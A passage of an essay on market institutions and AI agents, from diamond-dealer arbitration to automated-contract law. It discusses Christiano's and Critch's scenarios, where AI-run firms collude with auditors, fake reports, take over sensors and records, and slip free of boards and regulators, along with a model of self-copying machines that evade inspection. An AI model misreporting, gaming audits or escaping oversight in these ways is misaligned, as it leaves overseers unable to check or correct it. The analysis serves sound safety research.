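Milgrom and colleagues were more careful than some who cite them. They wrote that the judge might be a local official, and that the fairs' authorities controlled entry and locked up cheats. Because their mathematics doesn't depend on who employs the judge, the criticism removes the mechanism's most famous example without refuting the mechanism.

### Diamond dealers

A better and more recent example is the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). The club then had about 2,000 members, who sealed deals with a handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" (luck and blessing). Members had to bring their disputes to the club, which received about 150 a year. The two sides settled most of these in compulsory conciliation, and the club's arbitrators had to decide the rest within ten days of a hearing. A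 court could take three years, and a dealer with little spare cash might have to stop trading while he waited.

If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the case secret. If he hadn't paid within ten working days, the club hung his photograph on the wall and informed diamond exchanges around the world. This closely resembles the merchant judge's list of unpaid judgments. The threat was serious because about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States passed through a club member, and a dealer with a bad reputation would struggle to get stones.

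Because the arbitrators gave no reasons, dealers found it hard to predict how they would decide an unusual case. One dealer unknowingly sold a stone whose flaws a new treatment had hidden. The arbitrators fined him very little, because a careful dealer would not yet have known to ask about the treatment, but they intended to punish later offenders heavily. One arbitrator wanted to publish an explanation, since dealers who heard only about the small fine would learn the wrong lesson. Private tribunals in the cotton industry, which Bernstein studied later, are more open. They write down their reasons, and traders generally obey their rulings promptly.

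Diamond dealers also rely on the state. Members can't take their disputes elsewhere because the courts treat the agreement to arbitrate as binding. The courts can also confirm an award, which then has the force of a court judgment, though dealers seldom ask for this. The club's power to exclude members has limits too. It once expelled a dealer, Martin Rapaport, mainly because it disliked the price list he published. He sued, the federal competition authority began an investigation, and the club took him back. Bernstein reported that the club then began waiting for a court to affirm the arbitrators' decision before expelling members who refused to pay.

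She nevertheless concluded that fear for their reputations, not the courts or even the arbitrators, kept most dealers honest. Dealers told her that they traded on exactly the same terms with non-members, who couldn't be sure of arbitration. This is good evidence that private ordering can handle most of the daily enforcement of promises, but weaker evidence that dealers could have managed without courts, because the courts were available throughout.

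Public enforcement can also be cheaper than private enforcement. Milgrom and colleagues thought states eventually took over from merchant judges because a court that can seize a debtor's goods saves traders the cost of checking each partner. In their example, that cost was half the gain from trade.

Traders find it harder to arrange ownership privately than to arrange promises. Diamond dealers often leave stones with another dealer to sell, and under the trade's rules the first dealer still owns them. But when the second dealer went bankrupt, the courts generally treated the stones as his, and the first dealer lost them to the second dealer's creditors, who were outside the club and had no reason to follow its rules. Dealers began to file a notice of ownership with the state of New York for the largest of these deals. Traders can enforce many agreements among themselves if they expect to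 meet again or can look up a stranger's record, but they need a public register and a court to enforce a claim of ownership against everyone else.

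## The view that AI-run markets would weaken these institutions

Diamond dealers can rely on a court or a public register because judges and clerks keep up with the work. Several AI researchers expect people to fall behind once AI agents do most of the trading. In their view, the institutions could weaken without anyone attacking or repealing them. Courts would stay open, auditors would sign accounts and regulators would collect reports, but fewer and fewer people could tell whether these institutions still worked.

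The best-known versions of this argument are two stories from 2021 and a paper from 2025. Both stories end with people dead or powerless, but much of the plot before that is about auditors, boards, regulators and courts.

### Audits that nobody can check

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. His 2021 story describes an economy in which machine-learning systems run factories, design robots and choose investments. At first the institutions cope. Financial regulators close a fund that turns out to be a Ponzi scheme, though some investors lose their money. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. People respond sensibly by training the systems on the corrected figures, adding a heavy penalty for false ones, and appointing more auditors to check the first ones.

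These repairs work only if somebody eventually learns the truth, and that gets harder. The factories come to make mostly parts for other factories, using designs that people can test but not understand. Chief executives still talk as if they understood their companies, but they get their explanations from machine assistants. In some industries the regulations never change and firms work around them, while in others regulators adopt policies pushed by AI-assisted lobbyists. When criminals start using untraceable drones for attacks, new rules visibly stop the attacks, but people can't see how the rules work.

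Late in the story, an owner suspicious of a factory can choose between two kinds of machine auditor. One always reports that nothing is wrong. The other has learned to be sceptical, and always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms a person would understand. Neither report depends on what the factory is doing, so the owner learns nothing from paying for both. In the end, machines take over the sensors and records, and every report is favourable.

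Christiano didn't offer this as a forecast. He expected alignment to be somewhat easier, society less competent and the outcome better than in the story.

### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several versions of a story in which companies hand over management to software, and those that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, forming what Critch calls a production web. Waiting for banks slows them down, so they switch to digital currencies, which leave auditors without a useful paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely keep them quiet. Antitrust lawsuits fail because the American legal test is whether consumers are worse off, and the companies sell people plenty of cheap goods.

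Some of the legal and financial claims in this argument are weak. Antitrust is only one branch of law, and a company that poisons drinking water can lose in court however cheap its goods are. Many existing digital currencies record every payment on a public ledger. An auditor of the production web would probably have a complete record of the payments but no idea what they were for, so the web would be legible only to machines.

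In another version of the story, the institutions adapt, which makes it harder to dismiss. Banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why, and on how their objectives will benefit society. But some countries ask for less, attract the companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind. By the time people ask their governments to shut down the web of companies, too many others depend on it, and a government could do it only by fighting a civil war. Critch retells the story to show that it hardly matters which institution falls behind, or when, as long as competition keeps rewarding whoever automates further.

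### States that no longer need their citizens

In both stories, institutions lose track of what companies do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, focus more on why institutions serve people at all. They argue that people could lose control through a process they call gradual disempowerment, even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system plots to seize power.

People influence institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, the state can manage without them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. North and Weingast described the opposite case, in which the English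 Crown had to heed Parliament because it needed money.

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) also warns that AI could concentrate power and undermine political institutions unless people reinforce the local foundations of those institutions.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a further, circular problem for law. Many proposals for controlling AI agents rely on legal rules, but AI agents may soon help write and apply those rules. People might then be unable to take part in the legal system on their own.

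### What would be observed

These accounts combine at least five mechanisms, and some of them could operate without the others.

The simplest argument for this view is volume. A board that meets ten times a year and weighs 20 decisions at each meeting reviews a tenth of the company's decisions if there are 2,000 a year, but only a thousandth if AI agents make 200,000. Trading algorithms already act faster than anyone can review. But auditors have never needed to check every transaction. If 1% of a million transactions are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Volume does serious harm only when auditors can't recognise a faulty transaction. If that were happening, human reviewers would find a shrinking share of the errors that eventually came to light, and would find them later.

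Competition may also put firms at a disadvantage if they remain understandable to people. Suppose one bicycle maker spends $4 a bicycle so that its managers can follow what its AI agents do, and a rival spends nothing. If shops buy on price, the first firm has to absorb the $4 or lose the sale. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each handover to AI can look reasonable, and that market forces do little to check the cumulative effect because the harms, such as people losing the ability to direct their own lives, aren't economic. If competition were having this effect, firms that keep human approval would lose customers to similar firms that drop it, and boards would cite their rivals' speed as the reason for dropping theirs. Lenders could prevent this by charging opaque firms more. If opaque firms turned out to pay an extra percentage point or two on their loans,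 the competitive pressure to become opaque would be much weaker than Critch supposes.

Firms can also use AI to lobby. They could flood a regulator with expert submissions and draft the rules they want it to adopt. Passages from their drafts would then appear in the law, and officials would struggle to explain them without the firms' help. Firms have always lobbied, so evidence of AI's effect would have to show a change after AI made lobbying cheap. There might be no change, because AI makes lobbying cheaper for consumer groups too.

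If the argument about citizens becoming unnecessary is right, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages should fall, and governments should then pay less attention to voters. If only the revenue changed, that would be evidence against the argument. Norway has drawn much of its revenue from oil for decades and still answers to its voters, though it was a democracy before it found the oil.

Finally, rules can stay in force while the activity they govern moves elsewhere. Official statistics may still look healthy, because a regulator that sees less activity also sees fewer violations. Companies' use of electricity, land and freight is harder to hide. If it rose steeply while filings, inspections and court cases stayed level, the institutions would probably be missing much of what companies did. Fewer court cases alone would prove little, since firms might just be having fewer disputes.

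There is little systematic evidence yet. *Superintelligence and Law* cites an empirical study of gradual disempowerment, but the study isn't specific to the legal system.

### A model in which prices fail

Stories leave it unclear which assumptions their conclusions depend on. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) mathematically model one part of the problem, whether prices can weed out machines that serve themselves.

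Their economy has machines, a fixed supply of electricity and a consumer good. Each firm runs one machine, which lasts for one round of production. The firm decides how much electricity to give the machine, but the machine's software determines what it makes. A machine with setting *h* first makes *h* copies of itself, including its software, and then uses its remaining capacity to make the consumer good.

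Suppose a machine with *e* units of electricity produces 4*e*/(1 + *e*) units of output, and the economy has 100 units of electricity. With 100 machines, each gets 1 unit of electricity and produces 2 units of output. If every machine has an *h* of 1, each replaces itself and makes 1 unit of goods, so people get 100 units, the most this economy can provide.

Suppose a copying error gives a few machines an *h* of 1.1, so that each makes 1.1 copies and only 0.9 units of goods. If buyers can't tell these machines from the others, they pay the same price for the copies and give them the same electricity. After 25 rounds each faulty machine has about 11 descendants, while an ordinary machine still has one. The only stable outcome is an economy of 300 machines, each with a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to make one copy of itself, so people get nothing. Hidden quality stops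 people from trading in Akerlof's used-car market, but here they keep trading and the faulty machines multiply.

Prices can prevent this if buyers can read the software perfectly and act on what they read. In one equilibrium of the model, buyers pay nothing for a machine with an *h* above 1, so a firm that owns one leaves it unplugged rather than spend electricity on worthless copies. In another, buyers can read the software but pay the same price for every machine, and the faulty ones spread.

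Faulty machines can spread even when buyers can see almost everything. Suppose buyers get a reading of how many copies the parent machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 and larger errors steadily less likely. A sound machine's reading never exceeds 1.1, so buyers can safely scrap the copies of any machine whose reading does. A machine with an *h* of 1.05 goes over that limit one time in eight, so its line multiplies by 1.05 × 0.875, or about 0.92, each round and dies out. But a machine with an *h* of 1.01 goes over the limit only one time in 200, so its line multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and spreads. More accurate readings don't solve the problem, because the risk of detection shrinks faster than the advantage in copying as *h* gets closer to 1, so some smaller fault always gets through.

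Ely and Szentes conclude that anything short of perfect transparency leaves zero consumption as the only stable outcome. This depends on several assumptions:

- Machines copy their own software, and small errors in copying occur.
- People can't rewrite the software. They can only choose how much electricity to supply and what to pay.
- No regulator, court or engineer investigates when output falls.
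- Large errors in the readings become vanishingly rare near the limit. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with an *h* of 1.01 one time in 20, and its line would die out.

The result also describes where the economy ends up, not how fast it gets there. In the numerical example, the fastest-growing faulty line takes about 140 rounds to double, or about 14,000 if readings are ten times as accurate. People in a real economy could use that time to find the fault and rewrite the software. In the final state, machines and electricity are both free, so owners would lose nothing by unplugging their machines, but in the model they run them anyway.

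*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to this kind of evolutionary argument, compares AI to domesticated animals. Human buyers may prefer docile and obedient systems, so even ruthless competition between firms needn't favour selfish ones. The paper accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. The comparison is a good answer to the assumption that nobody intervenes, but it is weaker where faults are hard to see. A breeder can tell which dogs bite, while a buyer of AI software may need someone to test it and publish the results. The evolutionary argument is a reasonable case for rules that require this.

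### Why would a company turn against its owners?

Christiano found the production web puzzling, although it resembled his own story. The companies in Critch's scenario pursue production for its own sake, and Christiano asked why any company would do that if its AI systems did what the shareholders wanted. He argued that a loyal AI chief executive could compete as hard as any rival and then pay out the proceeds. If food or oxygen were running short, it would work to secure them, and it would warn the board about where things were heading.

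The blogger Scott Alexander raised much the same objection to his own scenario of an economy without people in an earlier essay, *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He argued that every company sells either to people or to companies that ultimately serve people, so a closed loop of companies trading only with one another should form only by accident. His example of such an accident is two pricing algorithms that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

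Critch answered that the boards would give up some of their control themselves. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first consults the directors often. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the AI to carry on without consulting them, even after it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law. Christiano replied that a system that keeps directors content while drifting away from what they want is exactly what alignment research tries to prevent.

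They disagreed partly about the word "aligned" and partly about how much it costs to keep people in control. Christiano thought it cost very little. He estimated that an owner who saves 95% when the average is 99% loses about half of their share of the economy while it grows 10,000-fold, though simple compounding gives a loss nearer a third. That owner still ends up thousands of times richer. This argument is persuasive for owners but less so for firms, because a firm whose costs are 2% higher can lose its customers within a year.

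A law that binds every competitor removes that disadvantage, so the outcome depends largely on whether governments can agree on one. Carl Shulman, who joined the exchange, thought they could, because the United States, its allies and China together had a large share of the world economy and already regulated companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into giving up control.

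Christiano's objection seriously weakens the production web story as Critch first told it, because companies with loyal AI agents have no obvious reason to starve their shareholders. But that loyalty doesn't protect people who own no shares. An AI agent can serve its owner faithfully while helping that owner weaken a court or escape a tax, and a state whose machines obey every order can still neglect its citizens. The objection therefore doesn't refute the argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

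Their critics have other answers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which favours companies that AI systems run and people own, argues that the returns from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that some kinds of disempowerment need a political remedy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and asks why society couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge. Society probably could deal with the problems that people noticed, but in the economy Christiano describes, people have stopped noticing them.

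### What owners lose to their agents

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, criticised an earlier post by Christiano, from 2019, on different grounds. Economists have long studied how someone (the principal) can get good work out of an agent who knows more and whose actions are partly hidden. The agent can usually extract some extra pay, called an agency rent, but economists have found that these rents are typically modest. They haven't found that cleverer agents cause bigger losses, and most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king, who needs people to manage his wealth. He doubts that the boy would do worse by choosing from more capable candidates.

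A small example shows why the losses are limited. A project is worth $100 if it succeeds. It has a 50% chance of success if the agent does nothing, and a 90% chance if he makes an effort that costs him $10. The owner can't see the effort, so she offers a bonus for success. The bonus must be at least $25 to cover the cost of his effort, because the effort raises his chance of getting it by only 40 percentage points. She then pays $22.50 on average for work that costs him $10, so his rent is $12.50. She still makes $67.50 on average, compared with $50 without the bonus, and she wouldn't offer it if it left her worse off.

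The owner is safe only because she knows what the agent can do, can tell whether the project succeeded and can rely on a court to enforce the deal. In Christiano's story, the factory's auditors help it fake success. If the agent could fake success at no cost, he would collect the $25 every time without making the effort, and the owner would be left with $25 on average, half what she would have had without the bonus. Economists have also written very few models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, so they haven't really tested the case that worries Christiano.

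Christiano said his argument did not need unusually large rents. AI systems might take ordinary rents, as managers and brokers do now, and collectively grow rich from them. People could also become wealthier and still lose influence, and a conflict would leave them worse off in absolute terms. Research on agency rents can estimate how much the AI systems would take, but it doesn't cover what they would do with the money.

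Hanson's reply is strongest for a single owner who hires one AI system for a task whose results she can check. It is weaker for a whole economy, because most of the models assume that courts can enforce contracts. One answer is that people would soon stop using AI agents they couldn't hold to a contract. An owner with no competitors probably would stop, but one whose rivals kept using them might feel unable to.

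## The view that AI agents will need these institutions and will keep or rebuild them

Hanson's argument about agency rents depends on courts that can enforce contracts. Some economists expect AI agents to need such institutions as much as people do. An agent that sells to a stranger has to find out who the stranger is, what they own and whether they will pay. If the agent guesses wrong, its owner loses money. AI-run markets might keep the old institutions, or build new ones that serve the same purpose, because traders would demand them.

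A bolder version of this view holds that the legal and financial system would work better if people rebuilt it for machines to read, even if people could no longer read it. Someone can accept that agents need contracts and property but reject this bolder claim.

### Names, contracts and records

Even a simple sale depends on more than property and contract law. If an employee makes the deal, the law must settle whether the deal binds the employer, and Hadfield and Koh add that both sides need a legal identity. In the fourth century BC, the Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames on its people so that it could tax and conscript them, and in ancient Athens people needed citizenship to own land or enforce a contract in court. In Hadfield and Koh's account, legal identity developed alongside trade and cities, as people began to deal with strangers. AI agents are also starting to trade with strangers,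 but they have no equivalent of a surname.

Agents also seem to benefit from contracts. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which AI systems that learned by trial and error cooperated better once they could make formal contracts with one another. Records of agents' past conduct are harder to design. A permanent blacklist might shut out an agent that broke one contract by accident, and buyers may choose a few agents with long, favourable records while equally good newcomers get no work. Erasing some old records can therefore improve a market, but erasing too many would let cheats start again.

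One objection is that agents may be able to trust each other in a way people can't, because they can read each other's code. In the earlier example, each merchant gained 1 from an honest trade or 2 by cheating. Suppose also that a victim loses 1 and that both get nothing if both cheat. Two merchants who knew they would meet only once would then both cheat. But suppose each sends a program that says "trade honestly if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise cheat". The two programs match, so each merchant gets 1. If one merchant sends a different program, the other's program cheats, and the merchant who switched gets nothing at best. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that honesty can be stable in this way without a court, a reputation or a second meeting.

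This works only if each agent can be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, and can understand that code. Today's agents run on neural networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and nobody can predict their behaviour by reading those parameters. Agents would probably need someone to test and certify one another's software, and that certifier would itself be an institution. Matching programs also would not have helped the diamond dealers who lost their stones to a bankrupt dealer's creditors, because those creditors had never agreed to anything.

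### Markets with designed boundaries

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, propose a plan for building a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The more permeable the boundary between this economy and the human one, the more easily trouble spreads from either to the other. They expect a very permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else. They suggest, among other measures, giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash among agents would do less damage outside.

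They also explain why this would be hard to arrange. Suppose a firm can earn an extra $1 million a year by letting its agents trade directly with ordinary banks. Doing so raises the expected cost of a crisis by $3 million, which 100 firms share equally. The firm bears only $30,000 of that cost, so it goes ahead. If all 100 firms do the same, each gains $1 million but bears $3 million in expected costs.

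Inside the boundary, agents would carry digital certificates. A marketplace could sign a certificate stating that a seller had completed 500 orders, and a buyer's agent could check the signature mathematically. The buyer would still have to decide whether to trust the marketplace.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of oversight. Automated monitors would watch every trade and flag suspicious ones. Automated adjudicators would then freeze accounts or payments where necessary and gather the evidence, and human experts would decide only the hardest or most important cases. If agents made 10 million trades a day, the monitors flagged one in 1,000 and the adjudicators settled 99% of those, people would have 100 cases a day to decide. That is manageable, but it includes only frauds that the monitors recognise. To find others, people would still have to review a random sample of unflagged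 trades, as auditors do. Tomašev and colleagues also want audit trails that human investigators can interpret, so their plan depends on keeping at least the records legible to people.

### A test market for restaurants and builders

The most detailed experiment is Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which AI agents bought meals or building work from other AI agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and the customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

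A purchase counted as a success only if it met every requirement, and the researchers valued a success at twice the average price of the items. If a customer required music and the dish cost $11 on average, the customer gained $12 when the agent bought it for $10 at a restaurant with music. The customer lost $9 if the agent paid $9 at a restaurant without music.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, two of the models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search the agents did worse, though most of the leading companies' models still did better than buying the cheapest matching dish without checking for music. Lengthening the list of search results from three to 100 cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

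The agents also took the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food. Some restaurants falsely advertised a Michelin listing or other awards. This brought them extra payments from GPT-4o and two small open models, but it almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

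These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Stronger models were better at resisting false awards, but they too preferred first offers. A market operator could remove the advantage of being first by holding all offers until a deadline and delivering them together in random order. Signed certificates would let agents detect many of the false awards. The experiment therefore supports the claim that agents need well-designed institutions.

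It is much weaker evidence that agents would build these institutions. The researchers supplied the register, the search engine and the payment system, and the agents had no chance to learn from past dealings. A more direct test would start agents in a market with no record of who had cheated, and see whether they spent part of their earnings to create one.

### Who would pay

Suppose a shared register of broken contracts would cost $50 million and be worth $1 million to each of 100 firms. Together they would gain $100 million, but none would build it alone. A platform that handled most of the trade and stood to gain $60 million would build it. The platform would then have good reason to keep rivals out of it, because a seller whose good record existed only there would find it hard to leave. Tomašev and colleagues want open standards to prevent such closed systems, but someone would also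 have to negotiate and pay for those standards.

Firms sometimes cooperate on this. Bansal and colleagues mention a payment protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses digitally signed instructions to show what an agent is allowed to buy. Payment companies have a reason to take part because they lose money when customers dispute a purchase.

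Traders have no similar reason to pay for an institution that mainly protects people outside the deal. A disclosure rule helps investors a firm has not yet met, and insolvency law helps creditors the firm would rather not pay. So the argument from need is convincing for identity, payments and records of performance, but much less so for institutions that governments have usually had to impose.

### When a supplier can copy itself

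Agents may also need institutions that people have never had. A human contractor's skill, duties and bank account all belong to one person. Gurney and Morstatter (2026) point out in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* that an AI agent can copy its skill without copying its account or its past promises, so it is unclear what the copy owns or owes.

Gurney and Morstatter's simulation had 16 suppliers, each with an exact copy. They served eight customers who posted 64 route-planning tasks, and the tasks competed for four units of computing capacity. The simulation ran three times under different rules for copies:

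- The copy became a new supplier, which owned its skill, did the work and kept the payment.
- The copy became extra capacity under licence. Temporary workers with no accounts did the tasks and then disappeared, and the original supplier collected the money.
- The copy became a successor, which inherited the original's promises but none of its money. The original and the copy shared each duty until one of them performed it and collected the payment.

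The agents completed every task under all three sets of rules, planning the same routes in the same time. But the market had 40 participants when copies counted as suppliers or successors, and 24 when they counted as capacity. An engineer watching the computers would have seen no difference between the three economies, even though they differed in which participants existed, who owed the work and who got paid.

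In a limited search, Gurney and Morstatter found no complete human equivalent of the successor rule, although the law on companies that split in two has some of the same features. The rule could protect creditors by making a copy inherit the original agent's promises, so that creditors could turn to either agent. Otherwise, an indebted agent could pass its best customers to a copy that counts as a new supplier and leave its creditors with an empty account. But every task in the simulation succeeded, so it did not test what happens when a shared duty fails, and the researchers draw no conclusion about efficiency or incentives. They also acknowledge that a search for new institutions may keep leading back to familiar ones. That would be good evidence that those institutions solve problems that machines share with people.

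### A legal system for machine readers

AI agents will have to read whatever institutions they use. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) describes an entrepreneur who wants to sell a piece of software online. He has to click through a registrar's website, type in his card details and enter a code from his phone. An agent could do this much faster if registers, price lists and payments were in a form that software can use directly.

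AI could also change contracts by making them cheaper to read. The manufacturers in Macaulay's study exchanged forms with conflicting terms that hardly anyone read. Suppose one order in 50 contains a conflict that costs the firm $2,000, and a lawyer would charge $600 to compare the two forms for an order. The comparison would save $40 on average, so the firm wouldn't pay for it. If an AI system could do it for 50 cents, it would be worth doing for every order, even if the system missed half the conflicts. Firms that already settle such problems by telephone would save less.

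A programmable contract goes further by carrying out the terms itself. In the earlier example, the bicycle firm agreed to pay $65 each for 50,000 unusual frames, then offered $45 once the supplier had bought its tools. A program could hold the full $3.25 million from the start and release $65 for each frame that passes inspection. The supplier could then buy the tools without fear of a lower offer, although the bicycle firm couldn't use the money for anything else in the meantime. Software can also check some facts without seeing the details, using a technique called a zero-knowledge proof. Tomašev and colleagues explain that an agent can use one to prove it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its whole budget, which a seller could use to set a higher price.

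All this requires software that works as intended, and methods for checking this have improved greatly. Ordinary testing tries a program on many inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that the program has some property, such as never crashing, for every input within a stated range. A separate, much smaller program called the proof checker rejects the proof if any step fails. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs an ideal job for AI, since it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense when the checker will reject it.

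Formal verification used to be extremely slow. Experts spent years verifying seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI company and its partner Theorem used Claude, Anthropic's large language model (LLM), to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that verification had previously been too expensive for almost everyone. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs rule out memory errors for any input of up to 64 megabytes, and Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

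The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Someone who read 1,000 lines every working day would need about 700 years to finish them. But people only need to understand the statement a proof establishes and trust the checker. They can therefore understand a guarantee even when only machines can read its proof. This is the best argument for machine-readable institutions, and it holds as long as people can still understand the statement.

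### What a proof leaves out

A valid proof can establish the wrong thing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a post for a company that verifies programmable contracts, describes two ways this happens. The proof may concern a simplified model that differs from the real program, or the formal statement may differ from what people wanted. Anthropic's project largely avoided the first problem by working on the compiled code itself, and it chose a property that is fairly easy to state.

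Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x.) The system added an assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. They also cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics. The checking software accepted 89.5% of its formal statements as well formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but places little confidence in a system merely because it is formally verified.

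The purpose of a commercial contract is much harder to state than the absence of a memory error. A proof can show that a program releases $65 for every frame the inspector passes, but not whether the inspector is honest, or whether the price of steel has doubled and both firms would now prefer new terms. A proof could also show that the program enforces a clause making the buyer forfeit its whole deposit because a message arrived one minute late.

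People have already lost money this way. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into the DAO, a fund that ran as a program on the digital ledger Ethereum, under terms that gave the code priority over any description of it. An attacker found a flaw in the code that allowed them to move out about a third of the money. Within about five weeks, most of those who ran the ledger agreed to change its records and return the money, while a minority who objected kept the unaltered ledger going. The investors recovered their money only because people went by what the code's authors had meant instead of the code itself.

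### Relying on an AI's account of the rules

If people can't read the rules, they have to ask an AI system what the rules are. Most people already depend on lawyers in this way, and many can't afford one, so an AI adviser could leave them better informed. But when a lawyer misreads a statute, another lawyer or a judge can read the same text and point out the mistake, which no person can do if only machines can read the rule.

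Asking a second AI system may not help much. Two advisers that each get 2% of questions wrong would both be wrong on only one question in 2,500 if their mistakes were independent, but copies of the same model may both be wrong on the same 2%. A proof checker can check each step of a proof, but not whether an explanation in English means the same as a formal rule. People would depend most on that translation, and nobody yet knows how to verify it.

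People would also find it harder to object. A shopkeeper who lost her deposit would have only her adviser's word for what the rule was, so she could hardly argue that someone had misapplied it. Legislators would have the same trouble amending the rule. Companies that supplied the advisers would gain some of the power that clerks in the Mekong Delta had over farmers who couldn't read the title deeds. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that programmers now want proofs partly because they no longer understand the programs that AI agents write for them. A proof can reassure them that a program won't crash, but it doesn't restore the understanding they would need to decide what the program should do instead.

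One partial remedy is to keep a human-readable version of each rule or contract, and to let that version prevail whenever the program departs from it. The DAO's terms did the opposite and let the program prevail. The remedy would leave traders with less certainty, because a court could sometimes reverse a payment that the program had already made.

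## Who owns, owes and is liable when an AI agent makes the contract

Before a court can reverse a payment made by a program, it has to find someone who can pay the money back. People who expect AI to weaken market institutions doubt that there will always be someone. Those who expect the institutions to survive reply that traders won't deal with an agent unless somebody is responsible for it. For now, American law and the United Nations' model law both treat the agent as a tool, so whoever uses it generally owns what it buys and is bound by the contracts it makes.

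### How the law treats automated contracts

American lawyers settled in the 1990s that computer programs can form contracts. The rule comes from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to act or respond without a person reviewing what it does. In one of the drafters' examples, a carmaker's computer orders parts, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges delivery. Under Minnesota's version, the Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or what terms they reached. A similar federal rule applies only if the agent's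 action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", which leaves courts some room to decide when it is, as Baker McKenzie's *Legal Accountability for AI Agents* (2026) points out.

The drafters reasoned that people are responsible for what their tools do because a tool has no will of its own. But they foresaw that AI might learn from experience and act autonomously, and they expected courts to adapt the definition if it did. They did not change the rest of contract law, so judges apply its ordinary rules to mistakes in automated contracts.

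The UN's commission on international trade law, UNCITRAL (2025), has published a more detailed Model Law on Automated Contracting, which binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court can look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A contract can be valid even if its terms exist only as computer code, which most people can't read. Attribution establishes whose action it was, but other law determines whether that person has to pay.

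### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows that the ordinary rules can be hard to apply. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these offers. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers, and over the next six days the old ones ran out.

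Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, from Quoine. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the few offers left that the customers might not be able to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, paying in bitcoin. Soon the best offer came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program normally set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether in case there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. The programs made 13 trades at 10 bitcoin or just below. The two customers owed about 3,093 bitcoin, far more than they had, for 309 ether that would normally have cost about 12 bitcoin.

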